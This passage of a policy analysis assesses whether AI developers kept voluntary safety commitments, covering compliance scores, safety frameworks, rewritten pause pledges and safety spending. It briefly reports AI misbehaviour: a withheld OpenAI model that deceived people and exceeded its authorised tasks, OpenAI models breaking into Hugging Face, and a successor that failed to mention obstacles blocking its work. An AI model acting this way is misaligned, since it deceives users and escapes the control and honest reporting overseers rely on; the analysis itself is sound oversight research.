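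Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half the pairs, so 75.6% is less agreement than it sounds. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

One indicator was whether companies had kept their promise "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Adobe had extended its program to Firefly, its image generator, and received the point. Salesforce had cited its bounty program as proof that it was keeping the commitment but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems, so it received a zero. The commitment's only other indicator was whether a company had set up new bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in its AI systems. Neither company had shown that it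 had, so Adobe scored 50% on the commitment and Salesforce scored 0%.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
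| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. The introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, giving the 17% average that also appears in the abstract. The detailed score table gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 22.9%. The lower figure fits the rest of the text better, because the researchers write that no company received full marks and that only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. The abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues also gives 17%. Three points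 out of 480 hardly affect the overall average, and on either count at least ten signatories had published nothing to show they protected their weights.

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten, none of which scored above 53%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a company could earn two of the 30 points just by belonging to the Forum, which exists partly to share information. Those two points are worth less than seven percentage points, or at most a fifth of the gap.

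The companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments more closely. Because all 16 companies signed, these comparisons can't show whether signing changed what they did.

### Why a zero may not be a breach

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or kept it and said nothing. Adobe, for example, had staff attack Firefly to look for weaknesses, but it received a zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks they tested for. Companies also have a decent reason to say little about how they guard model weights, since a detailed description could help a thief. Still, for each of the three security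 indicators, at least one company published enough to earn the point.

A company's failure to disclose is harder to excuse under the commitment on public reporting, because the companies promised to publish. Their reports should include the safety evaluations they carried out and the results of adversarial testing. Five of the 16 companies had reported safety evaluations, and five had reported results of adversarial tests. All 16 had described what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. A few of the missing reports may not be breaches, since the commitments excluded models released before a company signed.

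Some of the points are as hard to interpret as the zeros. The 92% for marking AI-generated content is high partly because half of the signatories did not make models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave those companies full marks by default. Anthropic received four points this way. Without those indicators it would score 20 out of 26, or 77%, which is a small change. For Cohere, whose total is much lower, the same correction reduces the score from 43% to 35%.

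The researchers also gave every signatory a point for taking part in a forum on AI safety, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Joining takes little effort, and they found no clear evidence that members shared information on risks there. The researchers were also generous when a company's record was mixed. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material.

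The scores are therefore best read as a measure of what companies could show, not exactly what they did. An earlier check by a different method gave similar results. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

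The study also covers only models released by December 2024, and the leading developers have since replaced all of them. No one appears to have repeated it with the same indicators.

### Which Seoul signatories have published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at the start and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. According to METR's separate list of frameworks, 12 of the 20 companies have published one.

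| | Framework published | Something less | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
| Later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised how it already governed AI but did not address severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same 12 companies in December 2025 that METR had listed in March. Nearly all the companies that published did so within weeks of the deadline, and those that missed it seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, so the total has probably not changed much since December 2025.

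The gaps matter more at Mistral and Z.ai than at Inflection, which lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before the Seoul summit and no longer competes to build the most capable models. Mistral and Z.ai still train large models and release the weights of many of them, and they cannot withdraw a model released this way if it turns out to be dangerous.

METR counts any company that has published a framework, regardless of its contents. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, applied a stricter test just after the deadline. It found that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. xAI's document was a draft that the company said it would finish within three months. The final version is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the draft.

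Companies also have to implement the frameworks they publish. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed developers in 2026, Anthropic and Meta said they had fully implemented most of the safeguards in their frameworks. The institute recorded implementation as still in progress at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, two years after the Seoul summit. Nobody outside Anthropic and Meta has confirmed those two companies' answers.

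### How much the frameworks promise

A company can keep every commitment in its framework and still have promised very little. Stelling and colleagues at the safety research group SaferAI measured how much the 12 frameworks commit their companies to. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The median was 18%, far below the 54% that a company could reach by copying its peers' best practices, and the gap varies by subject.

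| Part of the framework | Best existing practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% |

The ceiling is lowest for analysing risks, which makes sense because nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Governance has the largest gap, and scientific uncertainty is a much weaker excuse there, because any company could appoint a senior executive responsible for risk, as banks do. Only Anthropic's framework described such a position in detail, and eight of the 12 companies scored zero on this criterion. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

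Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not thought of. Their frameworks concentrate on known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies mostly addressed the risk of people losing control of a model by describing research they hoped to do, and said much less about the precautions they would take.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments and did not examine what happened inside the companies. They warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its document suggests. For example, a careful company might write a thin framework because it fears being held to a detailed one. The scores also reflect whether a commitment was present, regardless of how well the proposed measure would work. They were bound to be low because the comparison was with aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their methods.

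### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades developers twice a year on a much wider range of conduct. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades.

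| Company | Overall grade | Previous edition | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" here means a company's preparations for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Every company did badly at it. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy, and gave them credit mainly for their research. Whether a company signs codes seems to be a poor guide to its overall grade. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code and came last, while Meta refused to sign the EU code and came fourth.

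The institute takes a side in the debate over regulation. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. When the previous edition came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding standards, American Bazaar reported. The panel also leans towards regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, share serious concerns about advanced AI. Another member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws.

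One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the superintelligence statement. This probably made little difference to the results, because the indicator would have counted for one-sixtieth of the overall grade if reviewers had weighted everything equally. It would not have helped the companies at the top either, because no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed the statement, though Z.ai's chief executive had.

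Mistral had a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises developers who release their weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about ordinary uses of AI, where a bank and a school may want different controls. It is much weaker for severe misuse, because a customer who wants to build a weapon will not add the controls. It also does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

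The overall grades are of limited use in judging whether companies keep their promises, because the reviewers applied their own idea of adequate safety, which is much more demanding than the voluntary codes. A company could keep all its commitments and still get a C. Companies also get higher grades for disclosing more, as they do in Wang and colleagues' scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead both rankings, which gives some support to the order but could partly reflect how much they publish. The index's most informative finding on this question is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anyone can check this by comparing the companies' old and new documents.

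### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic's case attracted the most attention. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework at any company, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer contains that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and its decision depends partly on its competitors. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

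Anthropic's reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping on its own would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if the more careful developers paused, the less careful ones would set the pace. The new policy also added provisions for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and third-party checks on whether it follows its procedures. The reviewers who compared the nine companies still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed.

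The revision came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but competition is a more plausible explanation than fear of penalties because the law's fines are so small.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had already allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards protect the public less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. Critics often leave out the conditions it attached. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It does not appear to have announced any such adjustment.

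Google DeepMind has made a similar argument. It describes some of the precautions in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. The reviewers concluded that the company had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, said the company would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level, but the reviewers found that Meta had also retreated from its pause commitments.

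The companies' reasoning has some merit. The public is better off knowing that a pause will never happen than believing it will, and a company that explains a change to its policy behaves better than one that quietly ignores the policy. But a rule that depends on what rivals do can gradually weaken safety standards across the industry. Suppose each developer will release a model as long as it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. Seven consecutive releases at that limit would almost double the risk, even though every developer had followed its rule. Stelling and colleagues raised the same worry about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

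It is unclear whether these revisions break the Seoul commitments. The companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and they made no exception for competition. However, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also says that signatories' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish updates with their reasons. A generous reading allows a company to replace a firm promise with a loose one as long as it explains why. Under a stricter reading, a company may change how it meets a commitment but may not drop it, and the document does not name anyone to decide which reading is correct.

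On the generous reading, the clearest breach would be an unexplained change. Stelling and colleagues found some, and point out that without a log of revisions, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Frequent revision makes this harder. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from version 3.0 onwards.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each offer depends on several leading developers in different countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause. In effect, they have replaced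 their promises of 2023 and 2024 with requests for an agreement or law that would bind everyone, as supporters of regulation predicted would happen when promises became hard to keep.

### Late and missing documentation

Companies have also missed promises that would have taken little work to keep. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that full documentation would follow when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by outside groups.

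Much of that dispute depends on what counts as a release. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to publish reports on significant public releases, and a model that anyone can use is public in the ordinary sense, whatever the company calls it. A report that arrives three weeks late is also less useful to people who relied on the model in the meantime. Still, Google did publish, and the delay is a much smaller failing than skipping the tests would have been.

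xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, about six weeks later. An adviser to the company, Dan Hendrycks, denied that it had skipped tests for dangerous capabilities, but users had no results to look at until the card came out. xAI does not appear to have given a reason for the delay. Its record has not improved much since. The company did not answer the Future of Life Institute survey in 2026, having answered every earlier one, and the reviewers found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

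OpenAI also relied on a definition. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, saying that none was necessary because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This was probably true, since OpenAI already had more capable models, but a code that leaves its main terms undefined lets the company decide such questions for itself. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53 in early 2026 similarly depended on how OpenAI read a condition in its own framework.

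### When a company's own standard cost it something

If a company keeps a promise when doing so is easy, that is weak evidence that it would keep the promise under pressure. The few cases in which keeping to a standard meant losing money or time are a better test.

The clearest example of a company acting on its safety standards is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it deceived people more often and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Flagship models are extremely expensive to train, and OpenAI gave up the chance to sell this one while its rivals were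 releasing theirs.

The decision is hard to reconcile with Stuart Russell's statement in July, when the Future of Life Institute published its index, that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The company tested a model, did not like the results and withheld it, although no regulator forced it to.

But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another incident involving a model with known problems would have damaged its reputation and its position in court. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for businesses. So the decision shows that OpenAI's internal tests can lead it to stop a release, but not that they would if a dangerous model were also reliable, popular and well behaved towards paying customers.

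It is also hard to tell how strict the standard was. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. These results would fit a rule that a new model must behave roughly as well as the last one. Such a rule would keep behavior from getting much worse, but it would not establish that the last model was safe enough, and a more capable model can do more damage with the same faults.

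Anthropic has also kept to its standards when doing so hurt its business. Early in 2026 it limited access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write working attacks without human help, in some cases for less than $50 a run. It released a successor with added safeguards, Fable 5, to the public only in June. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, objecting to their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, the Future of Life Institute reports. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge found in August to be unlawful retaliation, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

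That refusal is probably the most expensive example of a developer standing by a written limit. Such limits can still be hard to monitor, because a company that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to take the customer's word that it is respecting them. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

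In each of these cases the company applied its own standard, and in none did it clearly act because of a promise to a government. The Pentagon dispute even set Anthropic against the government. The 2023 commitments do not say when a company must hold a model back, and the Seoul commitments leave the threshold to the company. A developer can therefore comply with a code without showing restraint, and any restraint it does show may not have much to do with the code. The public also hears mainly about the models that companies withhold, and has no comparable record of those that came close to failing a company's tests and went on sale anyway.

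## Do commitments produce safety research and spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employed safety researchers before any government asked them to sign a code, and would probably have kept employing them without one. The effect of a code is therefore only the research and spending that would not have occurred otherwise. No published evidence shows that an AI code has had a large effect. But companies disclose so little about their spending that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

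### Why additionality is hard to show

Codes on safety research have what economists call a selection problem. The companies most willing to sign are those that already do the research, because signing requires them to change almost nothing.

Companies also have commercial reasons to do some safety work. A model that ignores instructions or leaks a customer's data is hard to sell to a bank. Under the heading "Safety leads to sales", Fortune's profile of Dario Amodei notes that business customers also benefit from research on alignment and on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output). Basu reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the signing of the 2026 accord that "safety is how trust is earned". If he is right, companies would pay for a lot of safety work even if they had signed nothing.

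An example with invented numbers shows how easily a comparison can mislead. Suppose some AI companies sign a code in 2023 and others refuse. The table gives each group's average yearly spending on safety research, in millions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| Non-signatories | 10 | 45 | +35 |

After the code was introduced, safety spending rose by $60 million per company among signatories and by $35 million among companies that refused to sign. The increase among non-signatories was perhaps due to industry growth or to newer models that raised concerns across the industry. The $25 million difference between the two groups is therefore a better estimate of the code's effect than the full $60 million.

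This estimate is still not a good one, because it assumes that signatories would have added the same $35 million as non-signatories without the code. If they had already planned in 2022 to reach $90 million, the code added only $10 million. The result also depends on whether one compares dollars or percentages. Non-signatories multiplied their spending by 4.5. If signatories had done the same, they would have reached $180 million, so in percentage terms the code appears to have reduced their spending growth. And if non-signatories spent more to keep up with signatories, for instance to recruit the same researchers, the comparison understates the code's effect.

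King and Lenox could attempt this kind of comparison for the chemical industry. For AI, nobody has the spending figures for companies that signed or for those that didn't, and the second group would be very small because almost every leading Western developer signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments or both. The best-known developers that signed neither, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese companies that operate under different laws and in a different market.

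### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the most specific spending promise of any developer, and it did so outside any code. On 5 July 2023, sixteen days before the White House announced the first commitments, the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power, which is usually the scarcest resource in AI research.

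OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years in which its total would grow rapidly. That is much less than the 20% of OpenAI's total computing power that many people remember. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units, used that many in the first year and then tripled its use each year. OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples each year, according to the Epoch AI researcher Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Over the four years OpenAI would use 4,000 units, and the promised 20 units would be 0.5% of that total.

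OpenAI reportedly did not deliver even that. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the Superalignment team, who said its allocation never came close to the promised amount. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

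In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had lacked compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later *New Yorker* investigation, which put the team's share at 1–2% of compute.

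In its defence, OpenAI could have counted other teams' computing as well, since in the 2023 announcement it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said many other teams would contribute. Altman took roughly this line in the summer of 2024, when he described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That version is larger because it no longer mentions the 2023 total, but it is also looser because "safety efforts" could include filtering ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check either version.

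The pledge did help OpenAI recruit, and in December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But the episode shows that putting a number in a promise does little if the company can later decide what the number is a percentage of, which years it covers and whose work counts.

### What companies spend now

The best current figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which breaks down the company's use of computing power. From 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The share was about 12% in the part of the work that AI systems carried out themselves.

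Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they leave out work that makes models both safer and more capable, and the classifiers that screen user requests. The company also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a new model. A team of 50 people studying a small model might use very little, so the 6% is a poor measure of total effort.

Josh You estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, cost just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. If research and development took between a third and two-thirds of that, 6% would be roughly $200 million to $400 million a quarter, which is a lot by the standards of academic research. It is impossible to tell whether any of it is due to a code, because Anthropic has published only one week of data, from three years after it signed the 2023 commitments.

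Securities filings have not so far shown how much AI companies spend on safety. US accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research and development costs, but not to list safety separately. R&D World puts Anthropic's total at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, says on its cover that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. This allows the company to spend on safety at the expense of profit but does not set an amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main findings from the filing, including $131 billion in cash and about $800 billion in compute commitments. None is a safety budget, and he thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

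Data on staff numbers are even less complete. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, estimated in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Both counts depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher. OpenAI reassigned the remaining Superalignment staff, and some may have continued similar work under another title. Still, the estimated fall came within about a year of OpenAI signing the 2023 commitments, which include a promise to advance safety research, and its size suggests that the commitments did not protect the work.

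### Money for outside researchers

Four signatories of the 2023 commitments paid into a fund that looks more like a result of the codes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum days after the White House announcement and set up its AI Safety Fund that autumn. The fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models and develop tests for them. It has made two rounds of grants, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, and the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the latest recipients came from more than 100 proposals.

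The timing and purpose are consistent with the commitments having had an effect, since the companies had just promised to share information on risks and advance safety research. It is also easier to believe that companies would not have made grants to outsiders without the commitments, because they gain less from these grants than from research by their own staff. Some of the money reached useful projects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built to measure whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous work with viruses. Several developers have since used the test on their own models.

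But the fund is tiny. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* gives its total as "$10 million+", and part of that came from philanthropists such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spends $10 million on research and development every four and a half hours. A single round drew over 100 applicants, so the limit was evidently money rather than a shortage of people with ideas. The fund has also become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it until announcing its closure in June 2025, and the companies' Forum now manages the fund directly.

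Companies also make grants on their own. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million to outside researchers working on superintelligence, with help from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The programme was about as large as the industry's joint fund, and no code had called for it.

Amazon's safety framework, which the company published to meet its Seoul commitment, shows how a signatory can present existing programmes as a response to a code. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues reproduce, Amazon lists its investments in safety research without giving any amounts. Two of them are research centres with the University of Southern California and MIT that both opened in 2021, three years before the Seoul summit. Another is a San Francisco laboratory that mainly builds AI agents, which are products. The list does not establish that Amazon expanded its safety work after Seoul,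 though the company may well have done so.

### Counting papers

Published research is easier to measure than spending. The newest large count, *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and measures the share on safety by conference and year. These figures can show whether the field as a whole has turned towards safety, but not what any one signatory did.

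The totals in *Whose Safety?* also show why a company's raw count of safety papers means little. Three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, together accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025. A company could have tripled its safety papers over those years while safety became a slightly smaller part of the field.

Older counts of safety research are mainly of historical interest. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, which gives a baseline from before the first commitments. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, or fewer than three a month for the three companies together. The 2023 commitments were signed during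 this period, but without a comparison group, a rise after July 2023 would be weak evidence that the commitments caused it.

The think tank also asked which kinds of research companies had a reason to do anyway, because it would improve their products, their reputation or their standing with regulators. It identified three areas with few or no papers and weak incentives: training models to misbehave on purpose so that researchers can study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and designs meant to be safe from the start. A code's added effect would be easiest to see in areas like these. Anthropic has since published several prominent studies of deliberately misbehaving models, although none of the codes had included a commitment to such research.

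Paper counts miss much safety work and include some papers that are only partly about safety. Companies keep some findings private for good reasons, such as to avoid telling attackers how a safeguard works. Much of the rest appears outside conferences. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research by companies, nonprofits and the UK's AI Security Institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. None of the alignment work it cites had gone through formal peer review, so a count of conference papers would omit all of it.

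Surveys can also overcount safety research by including work that mainly improves products. Training models to follow human preferences began as alignment research, but it also turned a clumsy text generator into ChatGPT. Most surveys count a paper on such a method as safety research, yet the company would have paid for the work even if it had no concern about safety.

### What each instrument makes companies pay for

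The 2023 commitments include advancing "AI safety research" but do not specify how much. Under the Hiroshima code, companies should prioritise research on risks, and under the Seoul commitments, they should "continually invest" in their ability to assess and reduce risks. A company could keep any of these promises without increasing its spending. In the yes-or-no scoring by Wang and colleagues, a company with one adequate project would earn the same point for safety research as a company with hundreds of researchers.

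Other commitments require spending without setting a budget. The 2026 accord doesn't mention research, but a company that follows it has to pay an internal team and an outside auditor. The EU code requires signatories to evaluate their most capable models and give the staff who manage risks adequate resources. Suppose a proper evaluation takes 20 specialists three months and $5 million of computing. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, the evaluation costs $7.5 million per model, or $30 million a year for a company that releases four. The company has to spend this even if it has no wish to invest in safety.

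Binding rules may lead companies to do more safety research or only more paperwork. A company could meet a duty to evaluate by running the same tests on every model and hiring lawyers to write up the results. But a company that must prove something it cannot yet measure has a reason to invent a better test. No study appears to have measured which happens in AI, and the laws are too new for a good study.

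The closest evidence comes from pollution regulation. In a 1997 study of American manufacturing, the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that when environmental rules raised an industry's compliance costs, its research spending rose over the following years. They found little sign that the industry obtained more patents. The rules therefore seem to have led to more research, but perhaps not much more invention. However, patents are a poor measure of AI safety research, because companies tend to publish it or keep it secret.

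A rule could also set the amount. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research that outsiders can inspect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models two sources for the extra computing. A company can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from research on more capable models, which also delays those models. In the model's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same move cuts it to 14%.

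These results depend on Gan's assumption about how much safety a given amount of computing produces, which nobody knows. For people who draft codes, a more useful finding is that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well the research will work loses little in the model. The exception is safety work that also makes models more capable. This covers a lot of real research, and a minimum share would encourage companies to relabel it as safety research. Anthropic left such work out when it calculated its 6%, but a company that had to reach a legal minimum of 10% would want to include it.

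### What seems to have changed spending

The clearest recent increase in safety spending came after an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the computing power that work requires. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it would not bill customers for the monitoring. OpenAI had signed the 2023 commitments and, a year later, the Seoul commitments, but neither had led it to do this much monitoring.

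OpenAI's safety framework may be partly responsible for the slowdown. The second reason for the slowdown was a set of test results on 7 August, after which the company could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the framework's "critical" level of cyber risk. Having a written threshold thus helped lead the company from a test result to an expensive decision. But OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, five months before it promised in Seoul to have one. The money also went to monitoring and security, which may prevent accidents without adding much to knowledge about alignment.

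On this evidence, the codes probably produced a few small results, such as part of the AI Safety Fund and safety frameworks at a few companies that would not otherwise have written one. Larger spending seems to depend on what companies want to sell, on accidents and on their leaders' views. Anthropic has said it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on slowing development. That is a company's guess about its own behaviour, but it suggests that a joint agreement on pace could affect budgets more than a general promise to support research.

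### Disclosures that would settle the matter

Four kinds of information would make it possible to estimate what a code had added:

- Each company's spending and computing for safety research in every year since 2022, so that readers can see the trend before the first code.
- Separate totals for research, testing before release, monitoring and legal compliance, with a further category for work that also improves products.
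- Staff numbers under the same headings, along with the requests for computing that managers refused. Refused requests were what exposed the gap between OpenAI's pledge and its conduct.
- The same figures from companies that did not sign.

Companies could publish the first three now, but the fourth almost certainly needs a law, because a company that refuses to sign a code will rarely volunteer the data to judge it by.

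Computing power is the most promising place to start. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*) and plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures from inside the company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log the number of hours, model and purpose of each job its chips run, and publish totals that auditors can check. They think their basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors.

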